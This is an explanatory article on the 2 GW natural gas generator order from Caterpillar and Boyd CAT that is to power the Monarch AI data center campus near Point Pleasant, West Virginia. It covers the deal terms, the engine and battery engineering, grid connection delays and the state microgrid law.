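# The AIP, Caterpillar and Boyd CAT agreement to power the Monarch data center campus in West Virginia

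## What did AIP, Caterpillar and Boyd CAT agree to?

The Monarch Compute Campus is a planned complex of AI data centers near Point Pleasant, a town on the Ohio River in Mason County, West Virginia. On January 28, 2026, its developer at the time, American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIP), announced an order for 2 gigawatts of natural gas generator sets to power the campus. AIP ordered them from Caterpillar, the manufacturer, and Boyd CAT, which sells and services Caterpillar equipment in the region. Data centers have used such engines for backup power for decades, but at Monarch they would run day and night as the campus's power station. Nscale, a British AI cloud company, agreed in March 2026 to buy AIP and now develops the campus.

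### Watts, engines and private grids

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine makes or uses electricity. A toaster draws about 1,000 watts while it is on. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, or a thousand toasters, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Dallas Innovates' *North Texas’ Caterpillar Partners on Massive Project for AI Hyperscale Infrastructure* says the 2 GW order is enough to power up to 2 million homes. That allows 1,000 watts per home, a little less than the average American household draws over a year, so the true number is somewhat lower, though still more than the number of homes in West Virginia, which is under a million.

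The 2 GW is a nameplate figure, the most the plant can produce with every engine running at its rated output. On an ordinary day it will deliver less, because some engines will be down for maintenance and others kept in reserve.

A generator set is an engine and an electric generator built as one unit. The model AIP ordered, the Caterpillar G3516, has a piston engine. Gas burns inside its cylinders and drives pistons that turn a crankshaft, much as in a car but on the scale of a locomotive. The generator converts that rotation into electricity.

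These machines are piston engines, though some reports wrongly call them turbines. The Million Dollar Way (2026), an energy blog, reproduces a passage from the analysts at RBN Energy that identifies the model as the G3516FR and describes it as a reciprocating engine, meaning it has pistons. A gas turbine has none; hot gas flows through it continuously and spins a set of blades. The two are easy to confuse because most big gas power stations use turbines and Caterpillar builds them too. RBN adds that turbines could come later in Monarch's development. By RBN's figures, the G3516FR goes from nothing to full output in about seven seconds. A turbine typically needs several minutes, during which a data center's demand can change a great deal.

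Nearly everything written about the project uses the terms "behind the meter" and "microgrid". A utility's meter marks where the public grid ends and the customer's wiring begins, so power that a customer makes and uses on its own premises is "behind the meter". A microgrid is a local network of generators and users that can run independently of the public grid. A hospital with a microgrid usually draws power from the utility for most of the year and disconnects in an emergency. Monarch is designed to be more independent than that. Cleanview's *Monarch Compute Campus*, a profile by a firm that tracks energy projects, finds no public plan to connect the site to the grid at all. Without a connection, there would be no utility meter, and "behind the meter" would not strictly apply. The state has certified the project as a microgrid, and AIP was counting on that certification to build quickly.

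### The three companies

According to The Information, AIP was created on January 28, the day of the Caterpillar announcement. It was probably a joint venture between 8090 Industries, an investment company, and Fidelis New Energy, the Texas developer that had been working on the West Virginia site. The Information calls it a merger of the two, but AIPCorp's *American Intelligence & Power Corporation Signs Agreement to be Acquired by Nscale* (2026) describes them as co-founders, and CommercialSearch's *Nscale to Buy AIPCorp, Take Over 8 GW Megaproject* describes AIP as their joint venture. Both firms still existed in March, when Nscale listed them as AIP's separate sponsors. Cleanview also names LuminArx Capital Management as a financial backer.

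(The company's name has given people trouble. It appears as AIP, AIP Corp and AIPCorp, and the Office of Senator Jim Justice welcomed its arrival as the "American Power and Intelligence Corporation".)

AIP was a new company with land in West Virginia but no operating record when it ordered 2 GW of machinery. Its chief executive, Daniel Shapiro, and a co-founder, Bengt Jarlsjo, had worked together for more than 20 years on project development, financing and construction, among other things. They planned for AIP to own and run the power plant, sell its output to the operators of large data centers, and then repeat the model elsewhere in the United States. Monarch was the first site and the only one named.

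Caterpillar, based in Irving, Texas, had sales and revenues of $64.8 billion in 2024. Most people know it for bulldozers, but it also makes diesel and gas engines, industrial turbines and locomotives. Its lending arm, Caterpillar Financial, matters to this deal.

Customers mostly buy Caterpillar machines from independent dealers, each with its own territory. Boyd CAT, a family-owned business, covers West Virginia, Kentucky, southern Indiana and southeastern Ohio from more than twenty locations. It sells and rents equipment, stocks parts, and runs workshops that rebuild worn engines. Rebuilding matters for a 2 GW order because piston engines in continuous use wear out on a schedule, and a plant with many of them will have some apart for rebuilding at any given time. Modern Power Systems' *Caterpillar to supply 2 GW to AIP's Monarch campus* describes the dealer's role as on-site support.

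The announcement does not specify whether Caterpillar or Boyd CAT is the formal seller. Normally the seller would be the dealer, Boyd CAT. If that holds here, a family firm is a party to one of the larger engine orders in the industry. How the two companies would split the loss if the buyer failed to pay is private.

### An order, an alliance and an offer of credit

Caterpillar (2026) published the terms in a joint press release with AIP and Boyd CAT. The release mixes three arrangements, some much more binding than others.

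The purchase agreement, which the parties had signed by January 28, is the firmest of the commitments. AIP ordered 2 GW of G3516 "fast-response" natural gas generator sets, to be delivered from September 2026 through August 2027. The sets have selective catalytic reduction, an exhaust treatment that uses a reagent such as urea to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Melissa Busen, who heads Caterpillar's electric power business, spoke of "primary, continuous-duty power at scale", terms the industry uses to distinguish this kind of plant from a bank of emergency generators.

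Batteries are to work alongside the engines, absorbing the fastest swings in demand. In the companies' release, AIP's order from Caterpillar covers only the generator sets, which the batteries will "augment". Marcellus Drilling News' *Huge New Data Center Coming to Mason County, WV* incorrectly includes the battery storage in that order. The companies did not disclose the batteries' size or supplier.

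AIP and Caterpillar also made an alliance agreement, which sets up what the release calls a "streamlined framework for collaboration" on choosing and tuning the equipment, operations and maintenance, spare parts, and later phases of expansion. The agreement gets Caterpillar's engineers involved early and puts Caterpillar in a good position for AIP's next order. AIP's target for the whole campus was 8 GW of generation, four times what it had bought, but nothing in the announcement commits Caterpillar to build the other 6 GW or AIP to pay for it.

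Financing is the least firm part of the agreement. The alliance "includes vendor equipment financing through Caterpillar Financial". In vendor financing, the seller's own lending arm advances the buyer some or all of the purchase price, usually with the equipment as security, and the buyer repays over time. Caterpillar routinely does this with excavators. For Monarch, the lending is to follow the delivery schedule, so AIP would borrow as machines arrived rather than all at once. But the release makes the financing "subject to customary terms and conditions", the standard phrase for a loan that still has to pass the lender's checks on credit, security and paperwork. The release gives no amount, interest rate or share of the price that Caterpillar Financial would cover, and it does not say that Caterpillar has agreed to fund the plant.

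Deliveries of the 2,000 MW were due to run from September 2026 to August 2027, an average of about 167 MW a month. The companies expected the engines and batteries to be ready to deliver power "within months" of arriving, and they said in a heading of their release that power delivery would start in 2026, with 2 GW online in 2027. That left at most four months after the first deliveries to install some sets and produce power in 2026, and about four months after the last to finish the job in 2027. The plan had little slack for a late permit or a wet winter, and the dates have since moved. Nscale now aims to deliver the first phase by early 2028, according to its *Monarch Compute Campus* page.

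### The price nobody gave

In January the companies did not disclose the price or the number of machines. They also did not mention a deposit or describe what either side would owe if AIP cancelled.

Of the missing details, the number of generators is the easiest to estimate. The Information reported in March that Nscale would link roughly 1,000 Caterpillar generators into one plant, or about 2 MW each, which fits an engine of this class. Caterpillar declined to comment to the publication. Marcellus Drilling News' *Mason County, WV Data Center* (2026) counts 984 engines in the April air permit application. Although that is close to 1,000, it includes both gas and diesel engines, so it is not a count of the generator sets in the January order.

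The price is harder to establish. The $2 billion figure in circulation comes from BriefGlance's *AI Data Center Power Demand Spurs $2 Billion Caterpillar-Backed Microgrid*, a short summary of Caterpillar's press release. The figure appears only in the headline. The text discusses the 2 GW, the vendor financing and the risks to the schedule without putting a dollar value on any of them, and Caterpillar's release doesn't contain the number either. Someone may have accidentally turned 2 gigawatts into 2 billion dollars. The figure has no visible basis and should be dropped.

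Senator Justice's office called Monarch a "multi-billion dollar" investment, and Nscale advertises more than $20 billion of planned capital spending. Both figures refer to the campus, though they can be mistaken for the price of the engines.

The missing deposit and cancellation terms matter because they would show how firm the order was. If AIP paid a large sum up front and would forfeit it by walking away, the order was strong evidence that the plant would get built. If AIP paid little and could cancel cheaply, it had something closer to a reservation, a place in the manufacturer's queue that it could use, resell or give up. Either arrangement could be described as "AIP has ordered 2 GW". A seller would normally want a substantial payment from a buyer as young as AIP before committing a year of factory output. That is some reason to think the order was firmer than a reservation, but it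 is only an inference from how such sales usually go.

These gaps are in what the companies chose to release in January, and later disclosures may fill them. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Nscale filed a public prospectus on September 18, 2026, for a listing on the New York Stock Exchange. A company selling shares there has to describe its material contracts.

### The site, and what Fidelis first meant to build on it

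The land is just outside Point Pleasant, in a part of the Ohio valley with heavy industry. A big coal-fired power plant stands across the river, and The Information reported in March that construction was about to start across the street on a factory to turn coal into fertilizer and other products.

The best figure for the size of the site is about 2,250 acres, or three and a half square miles, because both the company that assembled it and the company that bought it give that number. AIP's March release has 2,250 acres. Nscale (2026), announcing the purchase, wrote "up to 2,250 acres", while its web page for the campus now has "2,250+". Modern Power Systems and Adams (2026), in *W.Va. officials praise latest changing of hands*, give 2,380 acres, but the difference is only about 6 percent and doesn't affect the project. Baxtel's *Monarch Compute Campus*, a data center directory entry, gives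 1,100 acres for the main site at North Point Pleasant alone, with a separate expansion site at Lakin. The sources may be counting different parcels.

The target for the plant's final capacity is 8 GW, a quarter of which is on order. Caterpillar's release gives 8 GW, AIP's March release says "8+ GW", and Nscale uses "8GW+". Marcellus Drilling News wrote in January that the plant would eventually reach 10 GW, but none of the companies' statements supports that figure. Nscale also gives a figure of 1.35 GW for the first phase, which measures the computing equipment the campus would host, not the generators that would power it.

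Fidelis originally presented Monarch as a hydrogen project, not a gas project. According to AIP's March release, Fidelis began working on the site in 2021. In August 2023, Fidelis and then-Governor Jim Justice publicly announced a 1 GW data center campus with $5 billion of potential investment. The campus was to run on hydrogen from the Mountaineer GigaSystem, a plant Fidelis proposed to build next to it, with the carbon dioxide stored underground. State economic development officials approved the project the same year.

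When AIP relaunched Monarch in January 2026, the planned capacity had grown eightfold and, as Cleanview points out, the description no longer included hydrogen or carbon storage. AIP did not explain the changes in its announcement. It may have chosen gas engines because they can be ordered with a delivery date, whereas a hydrogen complex on this scale would have been close to a first attempt. The new plan offered data centers an early power supply instead of the low-carbon one originally proposed.

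The change came late. On October 7, 2025, West Virginia's air regulators held a public meeting on a draft permit for a company called MGS CNP 1, whose first three letters are the Mountaineer GigaSystem's initials. *Public Meeting on MSG CNP 1, LLC BECCS Facility* (Kessler and Andrews, 2025), the slides from the meeting, describes a boiler that would burn biomass, such as wood, and a unit to capture carbon dioxide. The draft let natural gas supply up to about a fifth of the boiler's maximum heat input and barred the company from selling the electricity it made. The equipment list also included a single 3,000-horsepower natural gas generator, limited to running 100 hours a year.

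Three thousand horsepower is about 2.2 MW, close to the output of one of the sets AIP ordered. Less than four months after that meeting, Fidelis's new company signed an agreement for roughly a thousand machines of that size, which would run around the clock.

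## How can hundreds of gas engines run an AI data center?

Nscale's April 2026 air permit application divides 864 of the engines into twelve groups of 72, with each group powering one wing of a data center building. Batteries would cover changes in demand that are too fast for the engines to follow. Mines, ships and remote towns have long run on banks of engines, but Monarch differs in the number of engines and in how its demand varies. Computers training an AI model can drop much of their demand and raise it again every few seconds.

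### From gas to chip

Caterpillar's *G3520 Gas Generator Sets*, a 2020 data sheet, describes a 20-cylinder machine with the same 2.5 MW output as the engines in the application. Gas enters at low pressure through an electronic valve that controls how much of it mixes with the incoming air. A turbocharger driven by the engine's exhaust packs the mixture into the cylinders. Each piston squeezes it to less than a tenth of its volume, a spark ignites it, and the hot gas drives the piston back down. The crankshaft turns 1,800 times a minute, with each cylinder firing 15 times a second, so the shaft gets 300 pushes a second.

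Most of the energy in the gas ends up as heat. At full output, the G3520 burns about 6.5 MW of fuel to make 2.5 MW of electricity, an efficiency of 38.6 percent. Roughly 1.3 MW leaves through the cooling water and 1.6 MW through the exhaust, with smaller losses elsewhere.

The crankshaft turns the generator's rotor, a set of electromagnets, inside fixed coils of wire, which drives current back and forth through the coils. A rotor with four magnetic poles turning 30 times a second produces alternating current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), the American standard. Caterpillar offers the G3520's generator at voltages from 380 to 13,800. A large plant would normally choose a voltage near the top of that range, since higher voltage carries the same power with less current and thinner cables.

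Current from the generators passes through switchgear, a bank of circuit breakers and heavy conductors that connects the machines and can isolate a faulty one. The batteries connect to the same network through inverters, which convert direct current from the batteries into alternating current and back.

Transformers then lower the voltage for the racks, the cabinets that hold the computers. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues, 2026) traces the power through one typical rack design. It arrives as 240 volts of alternating current and becomes 400 volts of direct current, then 51 volts, and finally about 1 volt at the chip. At a steady load, about 91 percent of the energy reaches the chip. Monarch's racks may use different voltages, but with similar losses and engines that are 38.6 percent efficient, about 35 percent of the energy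 in the gas would reach the chips. Losses in transformers, cables and batteries would lower that figure slightly.

### Twelve groups of 72

*Point Pleasant data center* (Ross, 2026), a newspaper account of the application, describes the layout. The first phase has three H-shaped buildings, each with four "power nodes", one for each wing. Each node houses 72 engines of 2.5 MW, so it can produce 180 MW. Together, the twelve nodes have 864 engines and can produce 2.16 GW, which is 8 percent more than the 2 GW that AIP ordered in January.

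Ross also gives each engine's power as 3,513 horsepower, which is 2.62 MW at the shaft. This is consistent with an electrical output of 2.5 MW. The generator would be converting about 95 percent of the shaft's power to electricity, which is reasonable for its size.

Of another 120 engines, six burn natural gas and 114 burn diesel. Ross lists their uses as emergency power, pumping water for firefighting and heating fuel gas. An isolated power station needs emergency generators because it has no grid to restart from if it shuts down completely. The generators run the controls, ventilation and pumps until the main engines are back. Diesel suits this job because it is stored in a tank on the site and does not depend on the gas pipeline. Plants often warm their fuel gas because it cools as its pressure drops on the way from the pipeline, but they normally use heaters for this, so the newspaper's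 list may include some equipment other than engines.

### Keeping the engines in step

On the public grid, many large power stations together hold the frequency close to 60 Hz, and one customer's demand is usually too small to move it. An isolated plant has to hold its own frequency and voltage.

To add an engine to a running group, a controller first adjusts the engine's speed until its generator's voltage rises and falls in time with the group's. The controller closes the breaker only after the voltages are in step, because connecting a generator out of step can damage the shaft. After that, magnetic forces do much to keep the engines synchronized. A rotor that gets slightly ahead takes on more of the load, which slows it, and one that lags sheds load and speeds up. As a result, all the engines on one network turn at the same average speed.

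The frequency then changes with the balance between supply and demand. When the computers draw more power than the engines produce, the rotors' kinetic energy makes up the difference, and all the rotors slow down together. Each engine's governor, a speed controller, responds by opening the throttle.

If each of the 72 governors were set to hold exactly 60 Hz on its own, they would work against each other, and some engines could end up at full power while others idled. A common remedy is droop, in which the operator sets every governor to let engine speed fall slightly as load rises, say by 4 percent between no load and full load. An engine at half load runs 2 percent below its no-load speed. Since all the engines run at the same speed, identical settings give them equal shares of the load. A central controller adjusts the settings to bring the frequency back to 60 Hz. The governors can also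 exchange load readings over a data link and hold 60 Hz without any sag. Caterpillar sells a load-sharing module and parallel-operation controls as options for the G3520. IronPros' *Caterpillar Unveils G3500K Gas Generator Set*, a product announcement, describes newer Caterpillar controllers that can scale from one generator to a whole microgrid.

Voltage needs similar coordination. A regulator on each generator raises or lowers the voltage by changing the strength of the rotor's magnetic field. If the regulators are badly matched, current circulates between the generators and heats them without doing any useful work.

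Whether the twelve nodes will be connected is unclear. Separate nodes would confine a fault to one wing, while connected nodes could share spare generating capacity. The Information's description of roughly 1,000 generators in one plant suggests some kind of link.

### A load that pulses

Training a large AI model takes thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that each GPU usually processes its own batch of data at high, nearly constant power. The GPUs then exchange results, and none can start the next batch until the exchange is done. Because they all follow the same schedule, the rises and falls in their power use add together instead of averaging out, as demand from thousands of households would.

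The sources differ on whether power rises or falls during the exchange. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* describes a short spike as the network between the computers fills up. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) describes a drop, and puts the swings at up to hundreds of megawatts within seconds. The pattern probably depends on the model and the hardware. The important thing for a power plant is that the whole site's demand changes at once.

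Utilities have recorded this on real grids. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that a year of measurements by Dominion, the utility that serves Virginia's large cluster of data centers, showed demand cycling about once every 2.5 seconds (0.40 Hz). The cycling had at first looked like a grid stability problem. Demand can also fluctuate faster within this slow cycle, at 5 to 30 Hz according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026). That paper also notes that inference, the everyday work of answering users' requests, may cause smaller swings because fewer servers change their power draw at the same time.

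The speed of each swing matters as much as its size. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) report in *EasyRider* that GPU power can go from peak to idle within milliseconds. The power supplies in the racks slow the change a little. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* estimates that a whole facility takes roughly 50 milliseconds, or three cycles of 60 Hz current, to change its demand.

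A rough calculation shows what that would do to one node. Assume the moving parts of each set store as much energy as the set produces in one second at full output, a plausible value for machines of this size. If all 72 engines are running and demand jumps by 45 MW, a quarter of the node's capacity, the frequency begins to fall at

60 Hz × 0.25 ÷ (2 × 1 second) = 7.5 Hz per second.

(The 2 appears because a spinning object's energy depends on the square of its speed.) If neither the engines nor the batteries responded, the frequency would be almost 4 Hz low after half a second, enough to make protective equipment disconnect many generators. The governors would open the throttles before then, but a gas engine needs time to make more power because the extra fuel and air have to reach the cylinders and the turbocharger has to speed up.

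Fast ripples can also cause mechanical trouble. The long steel shaft between an engine and its generator twists slightly and springs back at its own natural rates. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) warns that oscillations in an AI load can excite such resonances in rotating machinery, which could wear out a shaft or coupling.

### What the seven seconds cover

Caterpillar's product literature for the G3516 helps explain what the company meant in January by a seven-second ramp to full load. The product page *G3516 1500 kW* advertises the generator set as "Ready in 7 Seconds", and Caterpillar (2022) said at the model's launch that the engine could start cold and accept load in 6.5 to 7.5 seconds. This is the time it takes to bring a stopped engine into service. The fast start was a selling point for hospitals and other customers that need emergency power within ten seconds.

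An engine that is already running can react sooner. Caterpillar says both the G3516 and the G3520 can take on their full rated load in a single step. The G3520's data sheet lists its performance under class G2 of an international standard for generator sets. That class allows temporary dips in voltage and frequency and is meant for loads such as lights, pumps and fans. An engine can recover from such a step within seconds, but in a 0.40 Hz training cycle, demand would change again before the engine had settled.

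The engines can follow changes in power demand that last several seconds or longer, such as when a training job starts, customers log on in the morning, or air conditioning works harder on a hot afternoon. If one engine fails, the others can make up for its lost output. Batteries must cover the first few seconds of any large change and nearly all of the repeated pulsing in demand.

A bigger problem with the seven-second claim is that the engine named in January does not match the one in the permit application. Caterpillar lists the fast-response G3516 at 1.5 MW. At that rating, 2 GW would take 1,333 sets, and 864 sets would produce only 1.3 GW, less than the planned computing load. Two of Caterpillar's 20-cylinder models are much closer to 2.5 MW.

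| Caterpillar set | Output | Rated for | Time from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| G3516 Fast Response | 1.5 MW | Standby | About 7 seconds to accept load |
| G3520 Fast Response | 2.5 MW | Standby | Within 10 seconds to accept load |
| G3520K | About 2.55 MW | Continuous running | 4.5 minutes to full load |

The G3520's standby rating seriously limits its use for continuous power. The data sheet defines standby as typically 200 hours of operation a year and 500 at most, while a plant that never stops runs for 8,760. Caterpillar's current product page, *G3520 2500 kW*, lists federal certification for non-emergency use, so emissions rules do not restrict the set to emergencies, but this does not mean the engine can sustain its standby output all year. The G3520K can run continuously, and Caterpillar's *G3520K 2567 kW* lists an efficiency of up to 46 percent. However, the G3520K's high-response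 version needs 4.5 minutes to start, synchronize and reach full load, according to IronPros.

The January announcement and the permit application together imply a set that combines 2.5 MW, continuous duty and a seven-second start, but none of the three does. Nscale may be using the G3520K. When Nscale (2026) announced its purchase of AIP, it referred only to "G3500 series" sets, a family that includes all three. Nscale may instead be running a larger fast-response set below its limit. Caterpillar (2025) introduced a 3.1 MW version of the fast-response G3520, which would run at about 80 percent of its standby rating when producing 2.5 MW. Caterpillar could also be supplying a version not in its public catalog. The full equipment list in the permit application should identify the model.

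### How much battery?

The batteries would need to deliver a lot of power but store little energy. Suppose all 1.35 GW of computing alternated between full and half power, spending 1.25 seconds at each. The engines could run steadily at the average load while the batteries supplied 338 MW during each full-power period and absorbed 338 MW during each half-power period. Each pulse would involve only about 117 kilowatt-hours, less than two typical electric cars store.

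The batteries would also go through about 35,000 of these small cycles a day, and batteries wear with use. Jensen and colleagues, at Stanford, put storage in the rack and use software to manage the battery's charging so that it lasts longer. Filters handle the fastest swings, and the battery handles the slower ones. Their prototype handles 10 kilowatts, far less than a campus of more than a gigawatt would need.

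Batteries must supply more energy to cover for engines that are not yet running, and the amount depends heavily on the choice of engine. In the extreme case where all 1.35 GW of computing starts at once with every engine stopped, and the engines produce nothing until they are ready, the batteries would have to supply about 2.6 megawatt-hours for a seven-second start and about 101 megawatt-hours for a 4.5-minute start. A sensible operator would have most of the engines running beforehand, but even for a smaller power gap, the slower start would require nearly 40 times as much battery energy.

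Batteries can cause instability as well as correct it. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes a case in which Dominion saw an oscillation of 14.7 to 14.8 Hz spread from an area full of data centers for about two hours. The owner of one facility there confirmed that the cause was the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies, the battery units that protect computers from outages. Monarch's engineers will have to tune the engines, batteries and power supplies as one system, with no large grid to damp oscillations.

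Software can remove some of the problem at its source. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), by the operator of such a cluster, describes a program that gives the GPUs meaningless calculations whenever their real work pauses. The program can draw up to about 800 watts per GPU. In a trial on a large cluster, it eliminated the training pulses and reduced performance by less than 3 percent. However, the plant has to burn gas to power these calculations. The method also requires the cooperation of whoever runs the computers, which at Monarch may be a customer rather than the plant's owner.

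Leaving the pulses alone also wastes energy. Joshi and colleagues calculated that when a rack swings between 5 kilowatts and 510 watts once a second, efficiency from the rack's input to the chip falls from 90.96 to 89.45 percent. This happens because converters are less efficient away from their best operating point. If all of Monarch's racks behaved that way, the extra loss would be about 23 MW, the output of nine engines.

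### How many engines are spare?

Nscale does not specify whether the 1.35 GW in its plan to supply Microsoft includes cooling. If that figure covers only the computers, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 20 percent, the plant must supply 1.62 GW. The 864 engines can make 2.16 GW together, so 216 of them, or 0.54 GW, could be out of service for maintenance or failures.

A quarter of the fleet is a generous reserve, but that figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the 1.35 GW already includes cooling, there are 324 spare engines. If overhead is 30 percent, there are 162. If Nscale installs only the 2 GW in AIP's original order, or 800 engines, there are 152 under the same assumptions that gave the one-quarter reserve.

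Reliability also depends on whether nodes can share capacity. If each node stands alone, the 216 spare engines are split into twelve reserves of 18, and a node cannot meet its full load when 19 of its 72 engines are out of action. If each engine is unavailable 10 percent of the time, at random and independently of the others, a node would fall short for about half an hour a year, by the binomial formula. At 15 percent unavailability, this rises to about 75 hours. Good maintenance would therefore improve reliability more than a few extra engines would. Shortfalls would also be rarer if some of the outages were for planned work, because the operator can stagger it.

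The assumption that engines fail independently is the weak part of that calculation. A loss of gas pressure, a software fault in the controls or a severe cold snap could stop dozens of engines together, and 216 spares of the same type on the same fuel would not help.

The operator also has to decide how to hold the reserve. It could run 648 engines at full load and keep 216 stopped, relying on batteries while a replacement starts. Or it could run all 864 at 75 percent load, so that if one failed, the others could pick up its load almost at once. Based on the G3520's figures, running at 75 percent lowers efficiency from 38.6 to 37.3 percent, which means using about 4 percent more fuel for the same electricity. If the engines start quickly, the operator can keep more of the reserve switched off.

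The computers can also use less power in an emergency, which slows some work but is much better than losing a wing. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes a system called Dimmer, which the operator uses to lower the power limits of GPUs when electrical equipment nears its capacity, starting with less important jobs. Dimmer averages its readings over seven seconds to avoid reacting to brief spikes, so batteries would still have to cover the gap after an engine failed.

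### Engines compared with turbines

Gas turbine plants come in two main types. A simple-cycle plant releases the turbine's hot exhaust through a chimney. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam for a second turbine, which gets much more electricity from the same gas. In the table below, the engine efficiencies and start times come from Caterpillar, while the turbine figures and all the maintenance intervals are rounded values typical of the industry.

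| | Engines like Monarch's | Simple-cycle turbines | Combined-cycle plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at full load | 39–46% | 35–43% | 55–64% |
| Size of one unit | 2.5 MW | 5–430 MW | Often 400 MW or more |
| Fuel per unit of electricity at half load | About 11% more (G3520) | Often 20–30% more | Often 10–15% more |
| Start to full load | Seconds to 4.5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30 minutes to several hours |
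| Maintenance | Oil service about every 2,000 hours; major overhaul near 60,000 | Inspection of the hottest parts about every 25,000 hours | As for simple cycle, plus boiler and steam turbine |

Combined-cycle plants are much more efficient than gas engines. At 60 percent efficiency, a combined-cycle plant would burn 23 percent less gas than engines running at 46 percent, and 36 percent less than engines at 38.6 percent. Engines have no such disadvantage against simple-cycle turbines, and they do better when demand is low. An operator with 72 engines can also shut some down and run the rest near full load, whereas an operator with a few large turbines has to throttle them back.

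The engines' small size is most useful for redundancy. If one fails, Monarch loses 2.5 MW, equal to about 0.15 percent of the 1.62 GW load. With 400 MW turbines, the same load would need five running, and one failure would instantly remove up to a quarter of the supply. Adding one turbine for maintenance and another for failures would bring the plant to seven turbines and 2.8 GW, well above the engine plant's 2.16 GW. Smaller turbines would narrow the gap, since a plant with 50 MW units would need only a few spares beyond the 33 required to carry the load.

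Running hundreds of small engines requires constant maintenance. If each of Monarch's engines ran three-quarters of the year and followed the service intervals in the table, mechanics would service about eight engines a day, and on average nearly two a week would need a major overhaul. The operator can spread out this routine work, but it requires a permanent workforce and a steady supply of parts. A turbine plant would have fewer but much larger maintenance jobs, each taking a big share of its capacity out of service.

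Larger piston engines offer a compromise. In August, Owens (2026) reported in *Caterpillar sales surpass $20B as generators for data centers take off* that Caterpillar is resuming production of a 10 MW gas engine it stopped making in 2022. Like other medium-speed engines, it turns more slowly than the G3500 series. Monarch would need 216 of them to reach 2.16 GW, or 18 per node, and each failure would remove four times as much power as a G3500 failure.

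## Why build a private power plant instead of using the grid?

The main reason is speed. A data center of Monarch's size can wait years for a grid connection. Gas turbines were also in short supply. By the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, had sold nearly all its production through 2028. AIP ordered engines in January 2026 and expected the first that September. West Virginia had also recently changed its law to let a developer run a private gas plant and sell the electricity to data centers without becoming a regulated utility.

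The developers also say that an off-grid plant protects other people's electricity bills. Daniel Shapiro, who led AIP and now runs Nscale's power business, said the microgrid was designed to serve AI "without impacting the ratepayers" (Hamilton, 2026, *AI data center aims for 2027 launch, 700 permanent jobs*). That is largely true while Monarch stays disconnected from the grid, but state law protects customers less completely than Nscale suggests.

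### Waiting for a grid connection

PJM runs the high-voltage grid and power market covering West Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, but a new data center applies to the local utility for a connection. Around Point Pleasant, that utility is Appalachian Power. The utility's engineers add the proposed demand to a computer model of the network and look for lines and transformers that would overload, including when another line is already out of service. They also check that voltage would stay within limits and that the network would recover from a fault.

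These studies produce a list of upgrades with estimated costs and dates. A large customer usually needs its own substation and may need new transmission lines. The utility also reports the expected demand to PJM, which adds that demand to its forecasts and plans any reinforcement the wider regional grid needs. A 2 GW campus is hard to supply without such reinforcement. For comparison, Appalachian Power's Mountaineer coal plant, also in Mason County, can produce about 1.3 GW.

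Building the upgrades usually takes longer than studying them. In 2025, large transformers took two to four years to arrive. A long transmission line also needs a route, land and state approval, and the states it crosses may not want it. For example, the proposed MidAtlantic Resiliency Link would cross part of West Virginia, but a staff engineer testified that there was little evidence it would benefit West Virginians, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *As Data Centers Eye W.Va., Local Communities Feel Overlooked*. The engineer expected that without the line, fewer data centers in Virginia would get power.

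PJM has no official average for how long a large data center waits to connect to the grid, because each utility handles its own customers. Dominion said in 2024 that the biggest new sites in northern Virginia's crowded data center cluster could wait up to seven years. A site in Mason County might connect sooner.

Developers of new power plants apply to PJM directly and have also faced long delays. PJM stopped reviewing new applications in 2022 to work through a backlog, and the first application window under its new rules closed in spring 2026. RMI, an energy research group, found that plants starting up in PJM in 2025 took more than eight years on average from application to operation, up from less than two years in 2008. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, put the typical time nationwide at nearly five years for plants completed in 2023. These figures include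 financing and construction, so PJM's studies account for only part of the delay.

Data centers may soon have an option between building a private plant and relying fully on the grid. In December 2025, federal regulators ordered PJM to offer new kinds of service to large customers located beside power plants. These customers could connect sooner if they accepted interruptions or capped how much power they drew from the grid.

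### Waiting for a turbine

A plant that never connects to the grid does not need PJM's studies, but its developer still has to buy generators. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 GW, or four years of production at the 20 GW a year it planned to reach in 2026. A buyer without a reservation could expect delivery around 2029 or 2030, and a combined-cycle plant might then take two more years to finish.

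AIP's engines were due 8 to 19 months after the order, but the date the plant can deliver power is a fairer basis for comparison. Nscale now expects the first phase to deliver power in early 2028, about two years after the order. That is still three or four years sooner than a large turbine plant ordered on the same day. Later buyers may save less time because Caterpillar's own order book has been growing.

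Building a private plant also means paying for more spare capacity. PJM aims for generating capacity roughly a fifth above its expected peak demand. Under the earlier assumptions, the capacity of Monarch's 864 engines would exceed the campus's 1.62 GW load by a third. PJM needs a smaller margin because power plants across its region back each other up, while Monarch would have to cover every failure itself.

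### What House Bill 2014 allows

Customers in West Virginia generally have to buy their electricity from a regulated utility. AIP planned to own the power plant and sell its output to other companies, so it needed an exception. The state had created one in 2022, but a gas plant would not have qualified. *West Virginia expands microgrid access for high impact data centers*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the 2022 program covered only renewable power for industrial businesses and allowed only two districts in the state, on former coal-mining land or land that the state had sold or leased.

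House Bill 2014 removed the renewable power and land requirements in 2025. It also lifted the limit of two districts for those where data centers use more than 70 percent of the electricity. (Hogan Lovells gives the figure as 60 percent, but it is 70 in the statute.) Governor Patrick Morrisey signed the bill on April 30 in Point Pleasant, near the Monarch site. Starner's *Making a Microgrid Out of a Mountain* describes Monarch as a project the legislation was designed to attract.

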